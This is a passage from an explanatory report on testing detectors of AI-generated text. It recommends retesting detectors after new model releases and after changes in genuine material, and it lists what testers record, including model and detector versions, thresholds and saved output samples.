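Nakajima and Mizuno recommend testing a detector whenever a new language model appears, on older models as well as the new one. With only an annual review, a detector could go untested on a new model for months. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested Pangram after the release of GPT 5.4 and found that it flagged only 34% of that model's outputs, although it was nearly perfect on older models.

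A first check can use just 200 outputs from the new model. The margin of error around a 90% detection rate would then be about 4 percentage points, so a fall to 50% would be obvious. For text, Nakajima and Mizuno suggest comparing each new model's vocabulary with that of earlier models to decide which releases need a fuller test.

Genuine material also changes over time. Ren and colleagues found that a method trained on abstracts from 2010 estimated that 15.1% of sentences in abstracts from 2020 were machine-written, when the true figure was probably close to zero. A user should therefore retest after a change in the genuine material, such as a new phone camera or audio codec, and after every update to the detector. It would also be sensible to retest every few months, since companies can change a hosted model without changing its name.

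When a model is released, testers should record its exact version and date, the settings and prompts they used, and any processing applied to its output. They should also record its known components and the models it was derived from, so that later tests can withhold related sources together. For the detector, they should record the version, the threshold and, if the developer will disclose it, whether the training data included the new model's outputs. Pangram retired the version Nakajima and Mizuno used soon after they finished testing, so a result without a version number may describe a product that no longer exists. Keeping a sample of the model's unedited outputs lets others repeat the test on later detectors, even after the model's developer withdraws it.
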